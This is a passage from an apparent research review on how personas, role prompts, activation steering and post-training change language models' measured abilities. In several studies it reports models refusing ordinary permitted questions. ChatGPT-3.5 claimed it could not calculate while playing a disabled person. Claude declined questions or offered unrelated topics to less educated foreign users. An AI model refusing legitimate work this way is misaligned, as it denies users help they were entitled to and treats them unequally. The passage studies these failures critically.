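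The largest age effect came from a task in which ChatGPT described 196 car models and an image classifier used the descriptions to identify photographs. The classifier identified about 4% of the photographs correctly with a 2-year-old persona's descriptions and 54.9% with a 20-year-old persona's. But the 2-year-old persona described a Hummer as a big car that "goes vroom vroom". ChatGPT was talking like a toddler, as instructed, so the low score is weak evidence of what it knew.

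### Social roles that lower scores

Personas can lower scores even when they imply nothing about knowledge. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics on 24 sets of questions, on subjects including law, physics and programming. The instructions asked the model to stay true to the persona, and one of the three versions told it to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities".

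ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well when playing "a human" as it did with no persona. When it played a physically disabled or religious person, it lost more than 35% of its accuracy, enough to take a score of 60% below 39%. With the religious persona, it lost 69% of its accuracy on college chemistry. Playing a man, a woman or a Caucasian person made no significant difference overall.

Many of the errors were refusals. When playing a physically disabled person, ChatGPT-3.5 sometimes replied that it could not do mathematical calculations, although it denied any link between disability and mathematical ability when asked directly. Refusals made up 58% of its errors in this role and 49% in the role of a religious person, but less than 11% in roles defined by race, gender or politics.

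Gupta and colleagues excluded refusals by comparing pairs of personas on only the questions the model answered in both roles. Large gaps remained. On college mathematics, for example, the model scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter. This comparison used one instruction and one run, so it is less reliable than the main results, which average nine runs.

Telling the model not to refuse, or not to rely on stereotypes, made little difference. Adding a relevant profession helped much more, such as changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. An expert role can therefore restore some of the performance lost to another role, even if it doesn't improve on a prompt with no role.

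Later models seem less affected. Gupta and colleagues found a significant loss on at least one dataset for 80% of personas in ChatGPT-3.5, compared with 42% in GPT-4-Turbo. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) lists Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores on ten MMLU subjects under twelve personas, including a refugee and a migrant. No score differed from the one under the basic prompt by more than 7 points.

### When the user seems less educated

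Describing the user can also change a model's answers, even if the model has no assigned role. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. In one experiment, the biographies of more and less educated users from the same country listed the same hobbies and had very similar wording. The table shows accuracy in percent on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

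| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| US, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iran, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| US, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iran, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell 26 points for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Llama 3 did worse with every biography, and among the American users it did worse for the more educated one. The extra text therefore seems a more likely cause of Llama 3's lower scores than the user's education.

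Refusals again explain part of the result. Claude declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. In one case, it explained nuclear bombs without a biography but offered to discuss fishing or folk music instead when the user was a less educated Russian. Claude's accuracy for five of the less educated foreign users fell by about 11 points on average, so the extra refusals could account for at most about two-thirds of the loss.

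Claude also sometimes answered in broken English or a rural dialect, as if the biography described its own character. We would expect this if the network treats a description of the user as evidence about the whole text, including the replies.

The differences were smaller in a more recent test. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) described users by 18 identities, including a high-school, college or PhD education. On TruthfulQA, the scores of three newer models typically differed from each model's average across identities by 1 to 1.5 points, although education mattered more than the other categories. One of the models, gpt-oss-20B, varied by about 4.5 points on the harder MMLU-Pro.

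How a question is written may matter more than what the user claims to be. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test prompts in the styles of different people and reported losses of up to 25% for personas who had not finished high school. But rewriting changes the question itself, so some versions may have been harder to understand.

### Pupils who know too much

Trainee teachers can practise on simulated pupils, and developers use them to test tutoring software. A simulated pupil is useful only if it makes the mistakes a real pupil would make, and chat models often don't.

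In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025), Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues asked models to solve 100 school maths problems as a strong or weak middle-school student. The weak student's description listed difficulties such as careless arithmetic, and the prompt told the model to make realistic mistakes. In a further step, the model checked whether its answer suited the student and revised it. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the seven models.

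| Model | No persona | Strong student | Weak student | Weak student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 97.7 | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 97.0 | 79.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 94.0 | 79.3 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 78.0 | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, got 99% right even when told to fail. It wrote hesitantly and made mistakes in character, but then corrected them. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that it did so because it was trained to check its own work. Claude's fall to 27% after revision looks deliberate, because its score dropped when it reconsidered whether its answers suited a weak student.

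These prompts asked for mistakes, so they mainly test whether a model follows that instruction. When Senthil Kumar and colleagues described the student in a single sentence as either above or below average at maths, the two versions produced identical replies.

A prompt closer to an ordinary persona had little effect on newer models. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) asked six models to take a Norwegian reading test as a typical fifth-grader who "may not always answer correctly". The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash among the highest, while real pupils in grades 4 to 6 averaged 68.7%. The persona can have lowered a model's score by at most 4.4 points, because the maximum was 100%.

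This result counts against the simulator theory. The sampling temperature of 0.7 explains some of the gap, since it favours the most probable answer. If a model gave the right option a probability of 69% and divided the rest equally among three wrong ones, this temperature would raise its score to about 83%, which is still well below the actual scores.

Role-played pupils can also be too weak. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-397B gave nearly every simulated student the same level on a given test, whatever the real student's ability. The simulated students averaged about 82% on a Brazilian science exam, where real students averaged 39%, but only about 50% on a set of Chinese third-grade maths problems, where real students averaged 83%.

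The same model did much better when it predicted a student's answer in the third person. Jiang and colleagues had it summarise the student's record, predict the likely mistake, and then write an answer constrained by that prediction. The simulated students averaged 38% on the science exam and 83% on the maths problems. In one problem, someone walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. The role-playing versions gave the correct average speed of 12. The third-person version predicted that the student would take the midpoint of the two speeds and answered 12.5. The real student also got the problem wrong.

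This method adds several steps, so the change of viewpoint may not explain all of the improvement. But one role-playing version had the same summary of the student and still gave everyone similar scores. Qwen evidently had more information about weak students than its role-play showed. This fits the view that training for correct answers makes the default Assistant hard to replace, even when the network could predict someone else's mistakes.

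Conversation can make it harder for a model to keep up a false belief. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils with assigned misconceptions. They chose conversations in which the pupil broke its profile at least once, so their data cannot show how often pupils do so. In the two lessons that used GPT-5.3, 55% and 67% of the violations involved knowledge or methods the pupil should not have had.

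They then repeated questions that had led to such violations. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3 again showed too much knowledge 62% of the time when it saw the question alone, and 88% of the time when it saw the original conversation first. Some increase was likely, because they had chosen conversations in which the model had failed, but most of the other models showed a similar pattern.

### Refusing, choosing a wrong answer or reasoning badly

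A model may score lower in a role for at least three reasons. It may decline to answer, as ChatGPT-3.5 often did when playing a disabled person. It may give a wrong answer that it could have avoided, as Claude seems to have done when it revised its work as a weak student. Or the persona may disrupt its reasoning, so that it fails to find the right answer.

Refusals are the easiest to separate because researchers can count them and then compare scores on the questions the model answered both with and without the persona.

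The other two explanations are harder to tell apart because both produce wrong answers. The probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters may help. If a model avoids the right answer on purpose, it should score below chance on multiple-choice questions that it reliably gets right without the role. A confused model should do no worse than guessing, unless a common mistake leads to one of the wrong answers. Scoring errors can also push results below chance, so researchers would have to rule them out.

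Removing the persona partway through an answer would show where the damage occurs. The model would write its working with or without the persona, then choose an answer with or without it. It would have to choose immediately so that it couldn't solve the problem again. None of the experiments above did this, but the two simplest possibilities would produce different results.

| Working | Final choice | Score if the role affects only the final choice | Score if the role affects only the working |
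|---|---|---|---|
| No role | No role | High | High |
| No role | In role | Low | High |
| In role | No role | High | Low |
| In role | In role | Low | Low |

Errors in the written working could still be deliberate, as when a model adds a careless mistake because a weak student would make one. To show this, researchers would need other evidence that the model had computed the right answer when it wrote the wrong one.

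The closest existing evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on user identities. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish true answers from false ones. The probes' accuracy stayed between 86% and 87% whichever user the prompt described, while the accuracy of the model's own answers varied by up to 3.8 points. They conclude that the user's identity changes which answer the model gives but not its factual knowledge. However, they did not assign a persona to the model itself. Their probes also test only whether the network can recognise a true answer, and a persona could leave that ability intact while disrupting the multi-step reasoning that maths problems require.

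## What happens inside the network when it is given a role?

A role prompt shifts a network's activations in a consistent direction. Adding the same shift directly to the activations can make a model sound like a lawyer or a professor without a role in the prompt. The network therefore represents the role in some form, but nobody has yet shown that a role lets a model use knowledge it could not use otherwise.

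### How one word reaches the answer

A network processes text in layers, and at each layer every token has its own activations. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while others called MLPs process each token separately. The model produces its answer from the activations at the last token, so a persona in the system prompt affects the answer only if attention heads carry information from the prompt to that token.

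In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) traced how a persona in the prompt affects the answers of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small chat model. Their system prompts differed by a single word, such as "good student" and "bad student". They took MMLU questions that the model got right with one word and wrong with the other, then copied one component's activations from the successful run into the failed run to see whether the correct answer became more likely.

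The MLPs in the first few layers and the attention heads in the middle layers had the largest effects. Copying the first MLP's activations only at the persona word had nearly as much effect as copying them for the whole prompt. The early layers apparently encode the word's meaning, and the middle layers move that information to the position where the model produces its answer.

The persona had a tiny effect overall. Negative words lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.27 percentage points compared with positive words.

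### Finding a role direction

To find the direction for a whole role, researchers ask a model the same questions with the role prompt and with its default prompt. They record the activations both times and average the differences:

$$v_{\text{role}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_i^{\text{role}} - h_i^{\text{default}} \right)$$

Here $h_i$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer while the model answers question $i$. The subtraction removes most of what comes from the question itself. Steering then leaves the role out of the prompt and adds the direction back while the model writes:

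$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_{\text{role}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and setting it too high makes the text incoherent. Karvonen's skill vector for chess worked the same way.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues applied this method to six occupations in two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered the same 90 questions in each role, 15 from that role's field and 75 from the other roles' fields. This kept the direction from representing only the subject matter. The researchers weighted the two sets equally and repeated the procedure 30 times for each role.

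The directions were stable. Each of the 30 versions was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's. Even a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, who would answer many questions alike, had directions about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama. Identical directions would be 0 degrees apart and unrelated ones about 90.

Steering worked much better on Qwen than on Llama. GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers and counted one as a success if it was coherent and fully in role. On Qwen, steering raised the success rate from 9.3% to 32.0%, while a random direction of the same size had no clear effect. The role prompt did about as well as steering overall, and much better on questions from the role's own field (80.0% against 55.6%). On Llama, steering raised the success rate by at most 7.0 points, leaving it about 20 points below the rate with the role prompt. Steering alone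 never clearly beat the role prompt on either model, but adding weak steering to the prompt raised success by another 5.0 to 7.8 points in most settings.

Llama's directions were about as repeatable as Qwen's, but they barely changed its replies. A clear direction in the activations therefore doesn't necessarily control what the model writes. The problem extended beyond roles, since a direction for French made Qwen write good French but failed on Llama.

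All these scores measure whether an answer sounds like the role. A steered "lawyer" could misstate the law and still count as a success.

### Steering towards correct answers

Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, did score answers for correctness. They used a maths teacher role for two sets of arithmetic problems and a quiz contestant role for CommonsenseQA, which has everyday questions with five options. They analysed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits them into many features, which often correspond to recognisable topics. They then steered the model with the 15 features that the role prompts had raised most.

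Wang and colleagues tested 27 settings, combining three models, three benchmarks and either zero, one or four worked examples in the prompt. Steering beat the ordinary prompt in 25 of them and tied in the other two. It beat the role prompt in 17, even though they used the best of five role wordings each time. The role prompt itself beat the ordinary prompt in only 12. The table shows accuracy in percent for two combinations of model and benchmark.

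| Model and benchmark | Worked examples | No role | Best role prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, SVAMP | 0 | 37.5 | 75.3 | 45.1 |
| Gemma2-9B, SVAMP | 1 | 79.2 | 75.7 | 79.8 |
| Gemma2-9B, SVAMP | 4 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0 | 31.9 | 27.3 | 39.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 1 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 4 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 72.7 |

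The largest gains came when the prompt had no worked examples. But adding a single example raised Gemma2-9B's score on SVAMP by more than 40 points, and one example can't have taught the model arithmetic. The low score without examples probably reflects how the model answered. Wang and colleagues cut replies off at 150 tokens, so a rambling reply might have ended before it reached the answer. They also list the models without the label that usually marks a chat version, so these may be base models, which are more prone to rambling. A role or a steering vector could raise the score just by making the model answer sooner.

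With four examples, steering added less than a point to either Gemma model's score on any benchmark. Wang and colleagues used different steering strengths for different models, benchmarks and numbers of examples. If they chose those strengths on the test questions, that choice alone could produce gains this small.

The features seem to push the model towards careful work on a particular kind of task. For arithmetic, the strongest feature corresponded to "math", and others to teaching, problem solving and analytical thinking. For the everyday questions, the strongest was "quiz". Several steered replies began with "Math is a process." In one problem, each pack of DVDs costs $107 before a $106 discount, and the buyer has $93. The unsteered model ignored the discount and divided 93 by 107, which was a failure to read the question properly more than a lack of mathematical knowledge. The steered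 model subtracted the discount first and correctly answered 93 packs.

The choice of features mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced the five strongest features with weaker ones, Llama's gain of 7.9 points on CommonsenseQA became a loss of 1.2. However, they did not compare the role with a direction taken from a plain request for careful work, so we can't tell whether the maths teacher role adds anything to such a request.

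Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025), in *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, make the stronger claim that steering can bring out expertise in a particular field. They built directions for 29 roles by comparing general requests with requests that someone in the role, such as a chemist, might make. The chemist direction may therefore represent chemistry as a topic more than the character of a chemist.

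Steering Qwen-7B with Potertì and colleagues' mathematician direction raised its maths accuracy from 24% to 30%. But the electronics technician direction did equally well, and the geneticist and chemist directions reached 29%. The starting score was no better than guessing among four options. For each role, the researchers chose the best layer and token position using the same questions on which they reported the gain, so some of the improvement is probably luck. They also tested what the directions meant by asking each steered model to explain an arbitrary symbol. Among the directions that improved scores in the role's own field, only 16% led the model to give an explanation related to the role.

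### Where the Assistant sits among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) mapped 275 roles in three larger chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They averaged each model's activations while it played each role, then found the directions along which the roles differed most. The main direction was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters lay at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the evaluators' end, and the role most like it across the models was "generalist".

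This suggests one reason why expert prompts have so little effect in chat models. Roles such as researcher and lawyer are already close to the Assistant, and the models usually adopted them while still identifying as an AI. When a user asked Qwen, in the role of an economist, where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. After Lu and colleagues steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. But this explanation is a guess, because the axis measures how much a character resembles the Assistant, not how much it knows.

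The axis seems to come from the base model. Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's replies through the base version of Gemma 2 27B and found nearly the same main directions as in the chat model. When they steered two base models towards the Assistant, the models completed sentences such as "My job is to" with more supportive jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious callings. Post-training thus appears to have built the Assistant largely from characters the base model could already produce, much as the simulator theory and Anthropic's persona selection model suggest. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found features that move a model between the Assistant and role-play in the same way as between the Assistant and storytelling, so the two changes may share some mechanisms.

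Lu and colleagues also limited how far the activations could move away from the Assistant. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned dangerous personas, with little change in scores for knowledge, maths, following instructions and emotional intelligence. A model's character can evidently change a lot with little effect on its measured abilities, although the researchers chose the settings partly because they preserved these scores.

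### Training on answers that a program can check

Many developers now train models on problems such as maths, where a program can check the final answer and reward the model for getting it right. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) claims that this training makes models less sensitive to personas. It tests 16 personas and measures stability as the worst persona's accuracy divided by the best persona's, so a value of 1 means the choice of persona makes no difference to accuracy.

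Qwen3 models, which had either received this training or learned from models that had, were more stable than Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, but these families differ in many other ways. For a fairer comparison, Oh and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems from GSM8K and tested it on the harder MATH500. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Worst persona | Best persona | Average | Stability |
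|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 28.6 | 46.0 | 42.5 | 0.619 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 34.0 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 0.675 |
| Rewarded, with random personas in the training prompts | 41.0 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 0.818 |

The ordinary training raised accuracy but did little to narrow the differences between personas. The gap between the best and worst personas shrank from 17.4 to 15.6 points, and the standard deviation across personas stayed at 3.8. Stability barely changed on GSM8K and fell slightly on easy coding tasks, from 0.741 to 0.721. Adding personas to the training prompts had a much larger effect. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the claim about ordinary training, though it involved one small model, and developers train their reasoning models far more heavily.

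Oh and colleagues explain the effect as a filter on style. In their model, a persona changes the style of a reply, and some styles lead to correct answers more often than others. Reward training makes the successful styles more common. If a persona gives the original model a chance $\mu$ of answering correctly, then after training with personas in the prompts the chance becomes

$$\frac{K\mu}{K\mu + 1 - \mu}$$

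where $K$ is greater than 1 and grows as the training allows larger changes to the model. With $K = 10$, a persona that started at 40% would rise to 87% and one that started at 80% would rise to 98%, so a gap of 40 points would shrink to 11. But the calculation assumes from the start that personas act only through style, so it can't serve as evidence that they do.

Reward training may also make models worse at staying in character. Ordinary reward training lowered Llama's role-play consistency score from 3.19 to 3.06, while training with personas raised it to 3.41. In a separate comparison, where two models solved maths problems while playing a kindergartener, an AI judge found the older Llama-3.1-8B more childlike than the much larger Qwen3-32B in 50% of cases and less childlike in 33%. This fits the earlier finding that o1 kept solving maths problems correctly while playing a weak student.

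### Does a role open up knowledge?

A probe can test whether a role changes what a model treats as true or only what it outputs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical figures, including Charles Darwin. They trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, then applied it to claims that the figures' contemporaries believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light.

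When given a system prompt, the model took on the character's identity in every test. The probe still scored the outdated claims close to other false claims on the same topics, with only a small shift towards true. The prompt also did not clearly lower the scores of modern truths that the character would have rejected. This suggests that the model mostly keeps its knowledge while it plays someone who lacks it. However, the probe may partly detect how plausible a statement sounds. A historical character also differs from an expert, whose role would have to help the model reach a true answer that it otherwise misses.

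Good evidence that an expert persona changes what a model can do would start with questions the model answers correctly as an expert but not under any other reasonable prompt, such as a plain request for careful work or a prompt that only names the topic. If the network's activations contain a direction that represents the role, adding it without the prompt should produce a similar gain on new questions, and removing it while keeping the prompt should cancel the gain. Directions for unrelated experts or for careful work should help less.

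None of these studies has produced such evidence. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues included a random direction and checked that their directions were specific to each role, but they did not score correctness. Wang and colleagues did, but they did not compare the role with careful work in general.

A probe for the correct answer could also show whether the role helps the model find the answer or only makes it give an answer it would have found anyway. In the second case, the probe would detect the answer equally well with and without the role.

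## Do the base and chat versions of a model differ in what they can do?

A chat model usually solves more maths problems on its first attempt than the base model it came from, while some base models are better at recalling facts. Post-training, unlike a persona, changes the weights, so it could in principle create an ability or destroy one. Experiments clearly show that it changes how often a model gives the right answer. Researchers still disagree about whether either version can give answers that the other can't, which is much harder to establish.

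### Recalling facts

In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) describe their entry in a contest where an open-weight model has to supply facts from memory, such as the area of a lake or the city where someone died. To choose a model, they asked the base and chat versions of four models for the areas of 100 places. They tried several wordings, drew 8 to 12 answers, and counted an answer as right if it was within 5% of the true figure.

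The table shows the percentage of places for which the most common answer was right and the percentage for which the right answer appeared at least once. In the completion condition, the prompt was an unfinished sentence such as "The area of X is".

| Model | Base, completion | Chat version, completion | Chat version, chat format | Base, right at least once | Chat version, right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
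| gemma-3-27b | 88 | 58 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| gemma-3-12b | 72 | 32 | 37 | 84 | 47 |
| gemma-2-27b | 72 | 64 | 64 | 82 | 77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 71 | 66 | 63 | 90 | 87 |

The chat format made little difference. The chat version of gemma-3-27b scored 59% in its usual format and 58% with the base model's completion prompts, so the gap of about 30 points between the base and chat versions must come from the weights. This is a cleaner test than the chess comparisons, where the models may have learned from different games. Khalil and Mourad reported each version's score with its best wording, which they chose using the same 100 places, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The eight-point gap for gemma-2-27b is only eight places and could well be chance.

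Across the contest's 475 questions, which were of six kinds, the base version of gemma-3-27b scored 0.684 out of 1 and the chat version 0.568. The two systems also used different prompts and different ways of choosing a final answer, so the model version may not explain the whole gap. When Khalil and Mourad ran the same completion system on both versions, the gap shrank from 0.116 to 0.085. It was also 0.085 for gemma-3-12b, but only 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and zero for gemma-2-27b. Post-training evidently doesn't have to harm recall, and the amount of harm seems to depend on how the developer does the post-training.

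### Forgotten or only rare?

Khalil and Mourad conclude that the chat version of gemma-3-27b "forgot facts it learned", because it produced the right area at least once for only 69 places instead of 95. Elsewhere they write that such facts become "extremely rare" in its output, which is a different claim. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent samples is

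$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance per sample | 10 samples | 64 samples | 256 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 73% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 27% | 72% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 23% | 63% |

When an answer has a 2% chance of appearing in each sample, ten samples will miss it more than four times out of five. If post-training erased nothing, but lowered the probability of the right answer to 2% for 32 of the 95 places, ten samples would still find the right answer for about six of them. The other 26 would look forgotten, and a drop of 26 is exactly what Khalil and Mourad found. With 256 samples, the right answer would appear for nearly all 32.

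Drawing more samples is therefore an obvious next step, but it also makes lucky guesses more likely. Suppose a model knows only roughly how large a place is, and spreads its guesses evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 1,000 square kilometres. About 2% would fall within 5% of the true area, so 256 samples would make the model appear to know it. A better test would check whether the true figure comes up more often than other figures of a similar size.

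A model may still encode a fact even if it never states it in 1,000 sampled answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three chat models about 1,700 questions with hard-to-guess answers, such as who wrote a book or married a particular person. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and trained a probe to recognise correct answers from the model's activations. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one the model had given. They did not test base models, so their results don't show whether post-training made these facts harder to produce.

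Brief retraining is a more direct way to look for hidden knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a network from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. They then retrained the network on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It scored almost 100% when they did this early in the training on new people, and 96% when they did it at the end. The retraining questions contained none of the facts in the test, so the network must have kept those facts.

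The same method would work for gemma-3-27b, though Khalil and Mourad did not try it. Researchers could briefly retrain the chat version on the areas of some places and then ask it about others. Knowing the area of Lake Victoria doesn't help a model work out the area of Lake Constance, so a return to 88% would show that the chat version had kept the facts. A score that stayed near 58% would be better evidence of forgetting than anything in the original experiment.

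Chat training might well both hide and damage what a base model has learned. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a network on two sets of facts and then only on new ones. Recall of one old set collapsed, partly recovered although the network never saw those facts again, and then slowly declined. In their account, the new training first shifts the representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which hides the facts but preserves the differences between them. Smaller changes to the representations of individual facts then build up and do lasting damage.

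Long training can also remove the traces that make relearning easy. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network relearned most kinds of suppressed rules in an artificial grammar much faster than an untrained network learned them, but it lost this advantage after long enough fine-tuning. Training a chat model for longer may therefore erase some of what the base model knew rather than only hide it.

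### Reasoning with twenty attempts

Researchers who study reasoning often allow a model several attempts. If $p_i$ is the chance that one attempt at problem $i$ succeeds, then pass@k is the expected share of $N$ problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

With $k=1$, this is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, it counts almost every problem the model can solve, even if only occasionally. A user would still need some way to recognise the correct attempt, as with the best-per-question scores for personas.

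*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models with their chat versions, with 20 attempts per question. On GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt, the larger base models did slightly better than their chat versions. Llama 3 70B scored 95.4% as a base model and 91.5% as a chat model, and Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, scored 97.9% and 95.8%.

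Without worked examples in the prompt, the chat versions of Kimi-K2 and Llama 3 70B solved only about 68% and 58% of the problems, while both base versions stayed above 90%. Kimi-K2's chat version scored 95.8% with examples, so it can do school maths. Its lower score without them probably reflects how it wrote its answers or how the scoring program read them.

The sampling method may also have favoured the base models. Munjal and colleagues started each of the base models' 20 attempts with a different likely first token, then always took the most probable next token. They sampled the chat models' attempts at random, which can produce the same reasoning many times. They acknowledge that they did not try the same method on both versions.

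Small chat models scored clearly higher than their base versions on the competition problems in Math-500. Post-training raised Llama 3 3B from 29.0% to 67.2% and SmolLM-3B from 72.0% to 86.2%. For larger models, the result depended on which program graded the answers. The table gives scores in percent from the standard grader and a second program, Math-Verify.

| Model | Base, standard grader | Chat, standard grader | Base, Math-Verify | Chat, Math-Verify |
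|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.6 | 59.8 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8 | 95.2 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

Changing the grader cut the base version's lead over the chat version from 10.8 points to 0.8 for Qwen3-14B, and changed which version won for Kimi-K2. The chat version won under both graders for only two models, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

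On MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, the chat versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-8B scored 3 and 5 points higher than their base versions, while the other six models scored higher in their base versions. However, the scores listed for the base versions of Llama 3 3B and SmolLM-3B are identical in six of the seven categories. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match so closely, so the large leads of these two base versions over their chat versions may come from a copying error.

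Base models are also hard to test fairly because their scores depend so much on the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised base models' scores on Math-500. On harder problems, such examples can limit how long a model reasons, so the developers leave them out. They also draw many samples for these problems, because base models often make formatting errors and their results vary a lot between attempts.

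### Does reward training add abilities?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether rewarding a model for correct answers teaches it new ways to solve problems or makes it more likely to use those it already had. They gave each base model and its reward-trained version the same prompts, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings.

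The reward-trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths and science benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each one.

Reward training can raise a model's score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 20% chance of solving each of 90 problems out of 100 and never solves the other ten. It scores 18% with one attempt and about 90% with 64. If reward training raises the chance to 90% on 70 problems but lowers it to zero on the rest, the trained model scores 63% with one attempt and 70% with 64. The trained model is still far more useful to someone who wants a single answer.

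With hundreds of attempts, a model may also reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that the models rarely got right. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by guessing. However, the starting models in the programming experiments had already been through some post-training.

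Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. It was already likely to write them, so they conclude that reward training brings out existing reasoning and does not add any. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get similar gains without changing the weights. They sampled solutions $a$ to a question $q$ in proportion to

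$$P_\theta(a \mid q)^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha = 4$, which makes probable solutions more likely still. A low temperature also favours probable text, but one token at a time. Suppose opening A leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to two solutions with probability 0.3 each. A low temperature favours B, whose total is 0.6. Karan and Du's method compares whole solutions, so it favours A. In practice, their program writes part of a solution, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point, and keeps or rejects each new version according to its probability.

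The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one final answer per question. HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests difficult science questions.

| Method | Math-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reward-trained on maths | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

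Lowering the temperature alone closes about two-thirds of the gap between the base model and the reward-trained model on Math-500. The new sampling method closes most of the rest, and it scores higher than the reward-trained model on programming, which the training did not cover. But it generates about nine times as many tokens. The base model evidently had much more ability than ordinary sampling showed. However, these are average scores, so a few problems could still have become solvable only through training.

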